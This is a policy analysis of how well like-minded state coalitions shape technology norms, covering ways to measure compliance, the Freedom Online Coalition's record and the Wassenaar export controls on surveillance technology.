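# The track record of like-minded state coalitions in shaping technology norms

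## What like-minded coalitions are and how to tell whether they work

A like-minded coalition is a group of states that choose one another for shared political values or interests and agree on common positions or rules outside a universal treaty. Governments have used such groups to promote free expression online, control exports of surveillance software, curb the market in commercial spyware (software that private firms sell for secretly breaking into phones or computers and reading their contents), keep some suppliers out of 5G mobile networks, withhold chipmaking equipment from rival powers, and set expectations for military AI. The newest efforts deal with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Members usually want to establish a norm, a shared expectation about how states or companies ought to behave, whether or not it is law, and they usually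 sign a pledge, a public commitment with no legal force.

A treaty open to every state would reach further, but it is much harder to get. International law binds a state to an agreement only if the state consents, a principle that Nordhaus (2015) traces to the 1648 Treaty of Westphalia in *Climate Clubs*. In bodies that decide by consensus, one government can stop all the others. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which governed world trade before the World Trade Organization, either party to a dispute, including the one accused, could veto the panel's recommendations and any retaliation. Members used sanctions only once in the agreement's history (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom 1996, *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*).

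A small group of willing states avoids vetoes by unwilling ones, so it can move sooner and, at least in principle, ask more of its members. But its coverage is limited, because the governments whose conduct prompted the effort often stay away.

Some coalitions can only issue statements and persuade. The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet, can turn down an applicant, but it has little to withhold from a government that never applies. A club gives its members a benefit that it denies to outsiders, so governments lose something by staying out. Members need more than shared values to exclude others. Their power to do so sometimes comes from the size of their markets, and sometimes from a chokepoint, a product or service that few suppliers can provide and that others cannot easily replace, such as the machines that make advanced chips.

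### Five levels of success

People who call a coalition a success may mean quite different things. If a group of states pledges not to use a certain surveillance tool, for example, that pledge could work at five levels.

| Level | What success looks like | Why it may mean little |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Governments endorse the text | Signing may cost them nothing |
| National law | Members write the promise into statutes, licensing rules or purchasing rules | Officials may not enforce the rule, or it may predate the pledge |
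| Members' own practice | Police, ministries and armed forces act as their governments promised | They may have acted that way all along |
| Company behaviour | Firms change what they build, or whom they sell it to | Firms may move abroad or find other buyers |
| Non-members' behaviour | States outside the group give up the tool or adopt the rule | They may have reasons of their own |

The levels need not come in this order. A vendor may drop a customer long before any parliament acts, and a government may pass a law while its intelligence service carries on unchanged. Evidence is scarcer for the levels lower in the table. Signatures are public, but the use of a secret tool comes to light mostly through leaks, court cases and forensic work on victims' phones. Which level matters most depends on where the harm comes from. If the worst abuses happen in countries that never signed, even perfect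 conduct by every signatory does not reduce them.

### Compliance and effect

Compliance is behaviour that matches what a government promised, whatever the cause. A coalition's effect is the change in behaviour that would not have happened without it. People often cite compliance as if it were effect, but the two can differ greatly.

Suppose forty states pledge not to use a surveillance tool that thirty-six of them have never used. A year later, those thirty-six still do not use it, two of the other four have stopped, and two continue. Compliance is 95%, but it would have been 90% without the pledge, so the pledge accounts for at most five percentage points, or two states. Those two may also have stopped for another reason, such as a domestic scandal or a better product. The 50% compliance rate among the four states that had been using the tool is more informative than the overall rate.

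This is the selection effect, in which compliance is high because those who sign were already doing what they promise. The pledge may still have done more than the count shows, since some of the thirty-six might have bought the tool that year if they had not signed. Counting signatories cannot settle this, which would take at least a comparison with similar states that did not sign.

Downs and colleagues made the selection effect central to the study of treaties. What they called the managerial school had found that states mostly keep their agreements, that punishment has little to do with it, and that the remaining lapses call for clearer rules and technical help. Downs and colleagues accepted the finding but disagreed with what the school concluded from it. They illustrate the mistake with a school board member who counts errors at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals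 by 75%. The counts are about equal, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking that an orchestra with little rehearsal time picks easier music. Governments pick treaties in much the same way, and seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

Downs and colleagues define the depth of an agreement as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. By that measure, some celebrated agreements look shallow. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms froze the number of land-based missile launchers at existing levels, at a time when the United States was building none. Downs and colleagues admit that depth is a crude measure, since someone has to estimate what would have happened otherwise. They also concede that the later treaties that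 eliminated intermediate-range missiles and cut strategic arsenals were deeper yet had no enforcement provisions, although the collapse of the Soviet Union makes it hard to know what those treaties achieved.

### Do commitments screen or constrain?

The most careful attempt to measure the selection effect concerns a commitment in the founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Members that accept Article VIII of the treaty agree not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that states that had accepted the article were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose such restrictions than states that had not.

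von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, went back to the same data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, and looked at what states did before they signed. The share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% about four years ahead of signature. That is hardly surprising, because the IMF generally urged members to accept the obligation only once they had removed most or all of their restrictions. Comparing signatories with everyone else is therefore like testing a drug by letting patients decide who takes it. Von Stein built a statistical model that estimates the decision to sign together with the later behaviour, and so allows for hidden motives, such as a government's commitment to liberal economics, that drive both. Signing then made a state 13 points less likely to restrict payments in its first year of open policy, and made almost no difference after that. On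 this account the article mainly screens: the effort of qualifying keeps out states that would not comply.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a commitment can screen and constrain at once. If breaking a promise damages a government's reputation, only governments that mean to keep it will sign, so a promise that constrains should also screen to some extent. They added that a state that brings its policy into line in order to sign is already responding to the treaty. They attributed most of the gap between the two estimates to modelling choices, especially how each model handled the passage of time, and little of it to selection.

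Their own method paired each new signatory with a non-signatory that had the same average record of restrictions over the previous four years and was similar in wealth, trade and other measurable respects. They found matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66 signatories. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1. The interval is wide, and matching can only account for motives that researchers have measured.

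Both sides accepted that selection happens and found some effect in the first year, but they disagreed about how large the effect is and how long it lasts. The exchange is, if anything, discouraging for technology coalitions. Article VIII is a legal obligation that states cannot formally rescind, and an international organisation checks whether they are ready to accept it. A declaration that any government can endorse at a conference filters out very few and puts less reputation at stake. There are also too few technology coalitions for this kind of statistical analysis. Researchers can still follow von Stein's advice for case studies, which is to look at behaviour well before signature as well as after it, and to ask what drove the decision to sign.

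### What the G7 scores measure

The best-known compliance figures for a like-minded group come from the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, which has graded the G7 governments on their summit commitments every year since 1996. Analysts choose some of the commitments, give each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none, and convert the average into a percentage. A government that partially complied with every commitment would score 50%.

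*2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) assessed 20 of the 148 commitments from the 2025 summit in Canada and found average compliance of 80%. The four previous summits had scored between 90% and 96%. The European Union, which the report grades alongside the seven states, scored highest at 95%, and Japan scored lowest at 65%.

G7 members have complied with their digital commitments about as well as with their others, and recently better. Scott, in *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*, counts 332 digital commitments since the G7 began, 70 of them from 2025. The group has assessed 22, and Scott puts average compliance with those at 74%, compared with 78% for all subjects. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, reports average compliance of 91% with the 2025 commitments on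 AI, quantum technology and digital policy, with the United States at 84%.

These scores look good, but they are weaker evidence of achievement than politicians suggest. The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) reprints a German leader's remark that independent monitors check which objectives the G7 achieves, and that the rate is about 80%. The grading rules, set out in the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), require new or altered effort after the summit, which helps avoid crediting governments for standing still. But strict causality is "not required", so a government that fulfils a commitment by chance can still count as complying, though evidence of a causal link strengthens a case. The scale of compliant actions starts with an official repeating the commitment in public. Analysts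 choose commitments mainly for importance and balance, but may also consider whether members can fulfil them within a year and whether reliable information exists, so the sample may lean toward promises that are easier to keep. Other rules can lower scores. For example, a member gets −1 if analysts search everywhere and find nothing.

Two of the Kananaskis results show the problem. Every member got full marks for promoting public and private investment in quantum technology, which a technologically ambitious government would want to do anyway. The lowest score, 31%, was for a promise to develop a roadmap for a minerals market, with minimum criteria. Two results prove little, but they fit the pattern that Downs and colleagues would predict. The scores also cover only governments, since the manual treats the response of companies and other private actors as a separate "second-order" matter,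 and there is no comparison group of similar states outside the G7. Of the five levels, the scores cover national law and members' own practice, but they also count many statements.

### How a club changes the calculation

If easy promises produce high compliance and small effects, a coalition that wants larger effects has to ask its members for something they would rather not do, and it needs a way to hold them to it. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two countries that each start with a 100% tariff. The threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%. With deeper cuts, countries gain more by cheating, so the threat has to be stronger. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain a cut of only about 37%.

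This kind of retaliation keeps existing members in line but does nothing about states that never join, which can free-ride, benefiting from other countries' efforts without sharing the cost. Nordhaus blames free-riding for the failure of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, from which countries withdrew once cutting emissions became expensive. "There were no penalties for dropping out," he told an audience at the Austrian research institute IIASA, according to IIASA's *A new model for climate treaties* (2014). He proposes making it expensive for countries to stay out of a treaty.

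Suppose a state loses 10 units by following a rule and gains 3 from its own compliance. It benefits from other states' compliance whether or not it joins the coalition, so those benefits don't affect its decision. Joining leaves it 7 units worse off, and a government that considers only its own interest will stay out. If the members make outsiders worse off by *E* units, that government will join only if *E* is greater than 7.

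Nordhaus works through a similar case for the United States. He assumes that all other high-income countries have joined a climate club that requires a carbon price of $25 per ton. Joining raises American spending on emission cuts from $0.3 billion to $11.9 billion a year, while the country's savings from reduced climate damage rise only from $7.3 billion to $10.7 billion, so it loses $8.2 billion a year by joining. If the club puts a 4% tariff on imports from non-members, the United States loses $15.6 billion a year in trade by staying out, which would be enough on its own to make joining the better choice. As a member it would also gain $36.7 billion a year by levying the tariff on others, so joining leaves it $44.1 billion a year better off.

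When Nordhaus ran the model for 15 regions of the world, none joined without a penalty tariff. With penalties, most joined as long as the carbon price was moderate. At $100 per ton, even a 10% tariff did not bring everyone in, and at middling tariffs the world ended up with a lower average carbon price than under a $50 target. Most countries preferred to pay the penalty, which was small because the club had so few members. A club that sets its demands too high can achieve less than a more modest one. Iverson (2024), in *Tiered Climate Clubs*, has since proposed adding a second tier of countries that avoid the tariff if they price carbon at a fixed fraction of the first tier's average.

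Nordhaus describes his club as an idealised blueprint, and two of its features are hard to reproduce in technology policy. His tariff benefits the countries that impose it, and the model assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. When a government refuses to export a valuable product, its own firms usually lose a customer, and the refused country may retaliate or build its own version. Technology coalitions therefore may not meet one of his conditions for a successful club, that members can exclude others at relatively low cost to themselves. The inequality also covers only the decision to join. A state that joins to get the benefit may cheat afterwards unless the other members can detect this and are willing to expel it.

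### Questions for each case

Of the four questions to ask about any technology coalition, the first two are what its members promised and who had to change. A promise to "promote" or "support" something requires much less than a ban or a licensing rule. In the example of the forty states, four had to change. Sometimes a company or a government that never signed has to change.

The next step is to establish what changed, at which of the five levels, and whether it changed before or after the commitment. A law in draft before the first meeting is weak evidence of the coalition's influence, unless its drafters were preparing to join.

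The last question is whether something other than the coalition explains the change. Common alternatives are a domestic scandal, a court case, commercial self-interest, and pressure from one powerful state that would have acted alone. The best check is to compare what a similar state outside the coalition did over the same years, if there is one.

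## The Freedom Online Coalition

The Freedom Online Coalition grew out of the Arab uprisings of 2011, when protesters organised on social media and several governments responded with censorship, surveillance and network shutdowns. That December the Dutch government held a conference in The Hague, where 15 countries (13, according to one of the coalition's later histories) endorsed a declaration on free expression online. The founders included the United States, Britain and the Netherlands, as well as Kenya and Mexico. Members worried from the start about looking like a Western group lecturing other countries, according to *An introduction to the Freedom Online Coalition* by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank.

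### What members promised

The signatories of the founding declaration made five commitments, which the Freedom Online Coalition (2021) summarised in a stocktaking report for its tenth anniversary. They agreed to share information about possible violations of rights online, work with companies and civil society, help people exercise their rights through the internet, promote free expression in their diplomacy, and encourage policies against censorship and against the export of technology for repression. Most of these commitments concern other countries, and a government could meet all of them without changing its own laws.

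The Tallinn Agenda, adopted in Estonia in April 2014, deals more with members' own conduct. Members reaffirmed that people have the same rights online as offline. They pledged to make government processes more transparent, promote the free flow of information, and strengthen "multistakeholder" governance of the internet, in which companies, engineers and civil society take part alongside governments. They also called for strong domestic oversight of surveillance. Estonian officials drafted the text over four months with a local academy and Freedom House, an American nonprofit that monitors democracy.

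A government that wants to join the coalition has to show a good domestic record on rights online. Members also consider how it votes in international bodies, how actively it promotes internet freedom abroad, and its standing in other initiatives on democracy and open government. They want members from a wide range of regions too, which can conflict with the other criteria. Members have no financial obligation.

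A member can leave by sending a letter, but expelling one is much harder. The annually rotating chair or one of the governments that assist it must recommend expulsion and make the case to the full membership, and a single objection blocks it. Members adopted this procedure in 2017 and had never used it when DFRLab described it in 2022.

The coalition had 29 members by early 2016, 32 by March 2021 and 42 by the end of 2024.

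### The 2016 evaluation

The most thorough outside assessment of the coalition is *Clarifying Goals, Revitalizing Means* (Morgan 2016). The coalition commissioned it from Susan Morgan, a consultant who had been the first director of the Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies and human rights groups. Between September 2015 and January 2016, Morgan interviewed 30 people: ten government officials, seven civil society members, four company representatives, three academics and six internet freedom experts who had no part in the coalition's work. Another 14 people, none of them from governments, joined a 90-minute discussion at a UN-sponsored internet conference in Brazil. Morgan also compared the coalition with five similar bodies.

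Morgan chose the officials and working-group members from names the coalition supplied, so the sample probably leaned toward people who were already engaged. The interviews also recorded opinions of the coalition's results, not the results themselves. Both limitations should have biased the findings in the coalition's favour, which gives the criticisms more weight.

Officials most often named better diplomatic coordination as the benefit of membership. They could work with like-minded partners across the usual regional blocs and use the coalition to persuade other parts of their own governments to take internet freedom seriously. Outsiders did not mention this benefit, because diplomats do such work off the record. Most interviewees complained of a lack of concrete results and struggled to identify any specific effect. People outside government also spoke of hypocrisy and doubted that signing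 the commitments made a difference inside member countries.

Morgan asked interviewees to rate the importance of eight activities from 1 to 5. Working groups that brought officials together with outsiders came first, at 4.38. Joint statements, the coalition's most visible product, came last at 3.43, and company representatives gave them only 2.75. The six outside experts gave their highest rating by far, 4.40, to the Digital Defenders Partnership, a fund that members set up in 2012 to help activists at risk. The fund is the nearest thing the coalition has to a tangible result, though several interviewees thought it did not need the coalition.

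Morgan found that members had to uphold the founding principles but nobody could enforce them. Nearly everyone wanted some continuing standard for members, and there was broad agreement that the coalition needed a way to suspend or remove them. All five comparison bodies already had procedures for members that broke the rules. For example, the 69 governments in the Open Government Partnership, founded the same year as the coalition, had each committed to publish an action plan and accept independent reporting on their progress. A transparency initiative for oil, gas and mining had two countries under suspension at the time.

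### Which recommendations the coalition adopted

The coalition acted on much of Morgan's advice about organisation. In October 2016 its members issued a work plan with 11 goals, according to the coalition's *FOC Strategic Review Outcomes by the Numbers*. New terms of reference in 2017 set out clearer criteria for joining, created an observer status and introduced the expulsion procedure. In 2018 an advisory network of 30 people from outside government gave civil society and companies a regular channel to the members.

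The coalition did less about money and accountability. Morgan had proposed tiered contributions and multi-year funding, but in 2021 members still gave voluntarily. In 2022 the unit that runs the coalition's daily business had a budget of about $625,000. Morgan had also asked for a periodic review of each member's performance and a procedure for outsiders to raise concerns about a particular government. The 2021 stocktaking describes neither. In 2023, when the United States chaired the coalition, members revised their terms again, and the coalition's *End of Year Report 2023* lists stronger "member accountability" among the changes.

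The Freedom Online Coalition (2021) published the results of a survey and three roundtables held for its tenth anniversary. Only 16 of the 32 governments filled in the survey. Members complained that the coalition had no strategy for putting the language it drafted into practice, and that few people had heard of it. They also thought that a policy of not criticising named countries held it back. The policy followed an argument over a 2013 statement against a Vietnamese decree restricting online speech. The decree took effect the month after the statement regardless. In 2022 Canada, then in the chair, persuaded members to allow statements on individual countries, which each government can choose whether to sign.

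### Members' own record

The coalition's entry criteria almost certainly create a selection effect, because it looks for governments that already protect rights online. Iceland joined in 2023, after several years at the top of *Freedom on the Net*, Freedom House's annual scoring of about 70 countries on a 100-point scale. Iceland's high score is therefore not evidence that membership works.

Comparisons with non-members also offer little support for the coalition. South Africa has never joined, yet in recent editions it has scored above Kenya, Ghana and Tunisia, all of which have chaired the coalition. When the coalition helped host the European launch of the 2024 edition, the encouraging examples presented were South Africa and Taiwan, which is an observer but not a member. These comparisons prove little by themselves because the countries differ in wealth, courts and much else.

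In 2025 Freedom House recorded the fifteenth consecutive annual decline in internet freedom worldwide, a run as long as the coalition's existence. The newest edition of its report, *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026), describes governments "across the ideological spectrum" putting up new barriers to information and expression, so the problem is not confined to the authoritarian states that the coalition set out to oppose. Freedom House sits on the coalition's advisory network and helped to draft the Tallinn Agenda, so it has no obvious reason to make the coalition's record look worse than it is.

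Members' own conduct came into question in three episodes. The first began in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents about mass surveillance by that agency and its British counterpart. The United States and the United Kingdom were both founding members. The coalition responded in part with the Tallinn Agenda, which included a passage on oversight of surveillance. A coalition working group also brought officials and critics together to discuss surveillance, but members did little with its recommendations, and some of the outside participants lost faith in the coalition.

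Two members of the coalition changed their surveillance laws after the Snowden leaks. In 2015 the US Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, following a court ruling against the programme. A year later the British Parliament put its agencies' bulk powers on a firmer legal footing by writing them into statute, with new checks by judges. The leaks, the courts and domestic politics explain both changes better than a shared commitment does.

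In March 2023, a decade after the Snowden disclosures, the coalition released its most specific text on members' own surveillance, a set of guiding principles on government use of surveillance technologies. The United States led the effort, as it did a separate statement on commercial spyware that month. The principles cover internet controls, video surveillance combined with AI, and the analysis of large datasets. They are voluntary, and their stated aim is to illustrate how governments can "maintain" their commitment to rights, which implies that they already honour it. Eleven states outside the coalition also endorsed the principles. Two of them, Colombia and Slovenia, joined the following year, so endorsement may have been a first step toward membership.

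The second episode involved Kenya, a founding member that chaired the coalition in 2012 and hosted its second conference. On 25 June 2024, as protesters against a tax bill stormed parliament in Nairobi, internet access across the country collapsed for several hours. The day before, the communications regulator had said it did not intend to shut down the internet. Operators blamed faults in undersea cables, but Freedom House held the authorities responsible, and the 2025 edition of its Freedom on the Net report recorded a steeper decline in Kenya than in any other country. Bangladesh, a non-member, improved the most, after an uprising removed its government.

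Eight months before the Kenyan shutdown, the coalition issued a joint statement condemning shutdowns around elections and calling on all states to refrain from them. The statement did not cover the Kenyan shutdown, which took place during a tax protest. The Freedom Online Coalition's *End of Year Report 2024* lists five joint statements for the year, none of them about shutdowns.

The decline has been slower in Georgia. In 2024 its parliament passed a law that requires organisations that get more than a fifth of their funding from abroad to register as serving a foreign power's interests. Police used force against protests over the law and against later protests that year. Freedom House has lowered the country's internet score in recent editions.

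The Freedom Online Coalition's *Fact Sheet* (April 2026) still lists Kenya and Georgia among its 41 member states, although neither attended the first two roundtables on the coalition's future in 2021. The coalition may reasonably have judged that it has more influence over a government inside than outside, but it has little influence over one that stops attending meetings and faces no review.

### Effects outside the coalition

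Supporters of the coalition usually first cite a resolution that the UN Human Rights Council adopted in July 2012, seven months after the coalition's founding. It affirmed that the rights people have offline also apply online. Officials told Morgan that the coalition had helped them use diplomatic channels to work toward it. That is plausible, but Sweden and the United States sponsored the text together with Tunisia, Brazil, Nigeria and Turkey, and the last three have never joined the coalition. The Council adopted the resolution without a vote, so governments that censored heavily evidently did not expect it to constrain them much. Turkey blocked Twitter less than two years later.

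The coalition makes a similar claim about the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024. It says it prepared proposals on human rights and multistakeholder governance, that negotiators used them, and that the final text reinforces many of its principles. The claim is more specific than most because it includes a specific text and a means of influence. But it is the coalition's own account, and many of its members would have argued for similar wording without the coalition.

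There is less evidence that the coalition influences what governments do to their own networks. Supporters most often cite Iran. When the Iranian authorities cut internet access during the protests of 2022, coalition members issued a joint statement. According to Komaitis (2026), in *Trump Ends America’s Leadership on Internet Freedom*, the statement was part of an effort to press technology companies to supply satellite links and tools for getting around the block, and it gave the companies political cover to step in.

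If Komaitis is right, the coalition changed company behaviour, which none of its other statements appears to have done. But Komaitis, a longtime advocate of an open internet, was writing in protest at the American withdrawal and offers no evidence from the companies themselves. Another strong explanation is that the US Treasury relaxed its sanctions in September 2022 so that American firms could offer Iranians more communication services, which removed a legal barrier that no joint statement could have lifted. The pressure also did not deter Iran, since members had issued another statement about shutdowns there by February 2026.

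Internet shutdowns have become more common worldwide. The advocacy group Access Now counted at least 313 in 52 countries in 2025, the worst year on record, up from 304 in 2024, according to Telecompaper's *Vodafone research examines growing trend of deliberate internet restrictions*. These totals do not show how long each shutdown lasted, but Rosson and Anthonio (2026) write for Access Now in *Deliberately forgotten* that indefinite shutdowns are increasing every year.

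These figures do not show that the coalition has failed. More people are online than in 2011, so governments have more to gain from cutting them off, and monitors have become better at detecting shutdowns. Without the coalition, there might have been 350 shutdowns in 2025 instead of 313, or the number might have been the same. At most, the counts rule out an effect large enough to reverse the trend.

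Members defend the coalition by saying that its work is slow and mostly out of public view. Diplomats persuade other governments in private, and agreed wording passes from a coalition statement into a UN resolution and, years later, perhaps into law. DFRLab accepts that the results of such coordination may not always be publicly evident. The defence has some merit, because a government that drops a planned internet shutdown after a private call from an ambassador will rarely announce it. Public evidence therefore probably understates what diplomacy achieves.

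Outsiders cannot tell successful quiet diplomacy from no diplomacy at all. The officials who took part are better witnesses, and their claims for the coalition are modest. In 2016 they praised it for helping them coordinate, and described the challenge of defining its work after the Snowden disclosures. In the 2021 roundtables the United States, Ghana, the Netherlands, Britain and Germany all said that it needed to move from setting norms to acting on them. If the coalition had a record of private successes, those discussions would have been an obvious place to mention it, even without naming the countries concerned.

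Like the Freedom Online Coalition, the Media Freedom Coalition is an informal group of governments that issues joint statements and takes advice from outside experts. Britain and Canada launched it in 2019 to defend journalists. It has regularly criticised named countries, which many members of the Freedom Online Coalition wanted their own group to do in 2021, when they cited it as a body to learn from. Yet independent researchers who evaluated the Media Freedom Coalition's first two years found that it had made minimal political impact, so naming countries was evidently not enough to give it much influence.

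In 2024 the Media Freedom Coalition's secretariat commissioned a paper on how to get more out of joint statements, with input from the Freedom Online Coalition. The paper recommended agreeing on a statement's purpose, including specific demands, and having governments publicise the text afterwards. It also found that statements help officials argue their case inside their own governments, a benefit that Morgan's interviewees had also described. This may be the most dependable effect that either coalition has, though it is on members rather than on the states they criticise.

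### The American withdrawal

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, including the Freedom Online Coalition. His memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), gives a single reason for all 66 withdrawals, that membership is contrary to American interests. The US government notified Switzerland, the coalition's chair for 2026, by letter on 10 February. The Freedom Online Coalition (2026) expressed regret and said it remained open to the country's return.

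The administration never explained why it withdrew from this coalition in particular. *U.S. Withdrawal from International Cyber Organizations Weakens Global Cooperation Against Cyber Threats*, by a former US official in Just Security, quotes its general complaint that the listed bodies were redundant, mismanaged, wasteful or a threat to American sovereignty. The article suggests several possible motives: a wider retreat from human rights bodies, hostility to programmes on gender equity, a belief that work against disinformation targets conservatives, and a wish to keep AI development free of human rights safeguards. It also notes the irony of leaving a coalition that opposes online censorship, as the administration says it does.

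Judged by its record of funding and leadership, the United States is a substantial loss to the coalition. In 2014 it increased an existing grant to give the coalition a secretariat, and it was still helping to pay for that office in 2022. It led the strategic review that began in 2015, chaired the coalition in 2023, and drafted two of the five joint statements in 2024. The former official expects its departure to weaken the coalition significantly and to embolden repressive governments. Komaitis thinks the coalition will survive, and perhaps become less exposed to American politics, but that its statements will carry less weight without a member that can back them with trade and security policy.

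The first half of Komaitis's forecast has held up so far. The drop from 42 members to 41 by April 2026 matches the American exit alone, which suggests that no other government followed. On 4 February, after the memorandum but before the formal notice, the coalition published its statement on shutdowns in Iran. By the end of the month 26 members and one observer had signed it, according to the Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Steering Committee Monthly Meeting #2 2026* (2026). That is about 63% of the remaining members, and it leaves some 15 governments that had not signed a protest against one of the world's best-known shutdowns. In March 2022, when the United States was still a member, 19 of roughly 35 members, or about 54%, had signed a Canadian statement on Russian disinformation. The subjects differ too much for a strict comparison, but members did not become noticeably less willing to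 sign once Washington had decided to leave.

The steering committee's other plans for 2026 were mostly familiar and included a joint statement ahead of a UN meeting on AI governance, training for diplomats with simulated crises over shutdowns, and regional consultations before the coalition's fifteenth anniversary in December. The committee also discussed the need to show countries considering membership a tangible benefit. DFRLab had raised the same problem in 2022, when it asked whether there was any downside to staying out. The American exit suggests there is very little, since Washington gave up its place in the coalition's meetings and statements but no market access, technology or money.

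## Wassenaar export controls on surveillance technology

Members of the Freedom Online Coalition promised in 2011 to encourage policies against the export of technology for repression, but the coalition had no power to stop a sale. Governments can stop sales through export controls, which legally require sellers to get a licence before selling listed goods, software or know-how abroad. Many of the countries where surveillance vendors operate coordinate their controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states. In December 2013 its members agreed to control two kinds of surveillance technology. The results are easier to trace than those of the Freedom Online Coalition because export controls have produced licensing statistics and, in one instance, a criminal case.

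### How the arrangement works

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies kept strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. Any CoCom member could veto another member's sale. The states that founded the new arrangement in 1995 gave up that power and admitted Russia. One aim of the change was to ease Russia's access to the world market in high technology, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit.

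Members keep two common lists, one of weapons and one of dual-use items, meaning goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military or security uses. A government proposes the wording of a new entry, technical experts from member states debate it during the year, and the plenary meeting in December adopts it if no member objects. Each government then writes the entry into its own law on its own schedule. Once it does, companies there need a licence to export the item, and that government decides whether to grant one.

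Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement can still approve exports of listed surveillance technology, and two members can give opposite answers to the same application without either breaking a rule. The arrangement is not based on a treaty and has no inspectors or penalties. Members tell one another about some of their refusals, but a member that refuses a sale cannot stop another from approving it.

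The arrangement's purpose also fits surveillance badly. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) describes the task as promoting responsible transfers of arms and dual-use technology, and so preventing "destabilising accumulations". That purpose suits tanks and missile parts, but a police force that buys spyware to read a journalist's messages does not upset any regional balance of power. The stated purpose therefore gives a licensing official no reason to consider the harm to the journalist.

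### The two items added in 2013

By 2013 researchers had embarrassed several European governments. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) recounts that researchers had found evidence that Egypt, Bahrain, Turkmenistan and Myanmar, among others, were using FinFisher, spyware made by the British-German firm Gamma. It copies a phone's messages and contacts and records its calls. The United Arab Emirates had used both FinFisher and a rival product from the Italian firm Hacking Team against the activist Ahmed Mansoor. In France, four executives of the firm Amesys later faced charges of complicity in torture in Libya and Egypt, which they deny.

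Britain and France, which each had a domestic vendor in the news, made the proposals that the plenary adopted, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States*. Britain's proposal covered "intrusion software" and France's covered the surveillance of internet traffic. Members negotiate in private, so the Export Law Blog's *More Details Emerge on Multilateral Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items* (2013) had to rely on a press release by Privacy International, a campaign group, for its details. Most of the engineers affected by the wording saw it only after governments had agreed to it.

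Under the definition, intrusion software must be able to avoid detection by monitoring tools or defeat the protections of a computer or phone. It must also either extract or alter data, or change how a program runs so that the program carries out instructions from outside.

Members controlled the systems, equipment and software that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, along with the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. In a product like FinFisher, the intrusion software is the program hidden on the victim's phone, and the controlled item is the system a police officer uses to infect the phone and read the data it sends back. The Wassenaar Arrangement later explained in a briefing that it left intrusion software off the list because every instance is different and any infected device could otherwise be a potential export violation.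 A victim who boarded a flight with an infected phone might have needed a licence. The text also excludes some ordinary tools, such as debuggers and reverse engineering software.

The French item, "IP network communications surveillance" systems, is much narrower. It covers equipment that works on a large carrier's network, such as a national internet backbone, and that analyses traffic, extracts content and metadata (such as who contacted whom), indexes the results, lets an operator search them for a particular person, and maps that person's contacts. A system that lacks one of these functions falls outside the control, as does one designed for marketing or for managing network quality.

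Wassenaar members added equipment that intercepts mobile phone calls to the control list in 2012. In 2019 they added software that police use to analyse intercepted communications and some tools for extracting data from locked devices.

### Adoption in Europe and Israel

The European Union added the 2013 items to its dual-use list, effective at the end of 2014. EU members must apply that list, so a voluntary commitment became binding law in 28 countries. One of them was Cyprus, which is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement and was then home to Circles, a company that sells phone interception and tracking systems.

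Israel, one of the largest exporters of spyware, is not a Wassenaar member but copies the Wassenaar lists into its own rules. In early 2016 its defence ministry proposed controls that went further than the Wassenaar text, then dropped them within months after the country's cyber industry objected. The ministry licensed sales by NSO Group, the maker of the Pegasus spyware, throughout the years when NSO's customers were hacking journalists. Wassenaar has influenced Israel's rules, but only to a limited extent, since the list determined which exporters had to apply for a licence while Israeli officials decided whether to grant it.

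### The dispute over security research

The United States agreed to the 2013 items but took more than eight years to apply them. In May 2015 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, that was stricter than the Wassenaar text required. Companies would have needed a licence to export the items to any country except Canada. Officials would have refused licences by default for products that include or support zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The bureau received nearly 300 comments, many of them hostile. Google warned that it might have to apply for tens of thousands of licences.

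The researchers argue that the controls cover their ordinary work. To prove that a flaw is dangerous, a researcher usually writes an exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of it. Many exploits fit the definition because they get past a protection and change how a program runs. Exploits themselves are not on the list, but the tools for generating or delivering them and the technology for developing them are. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their networks, use such tools every day. A researcher in Texas who explains a newly found flaw to a software maker in Germany may be exporting controlled technology. If the explanation has to wait weeks for a licence, criminals have longer to use the flaw.

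Defenders replied that the drafters were targeting products like FinFisher, as an analysis in Just Security explained, and had tried to distinguish exploits from surveillance software, which takes far more labour and an extensive system to run. Wassenaar's general notes also exempt basic scientific research and software that anyone can already obtain. The EU was already applying the same definition without comparable opposition.

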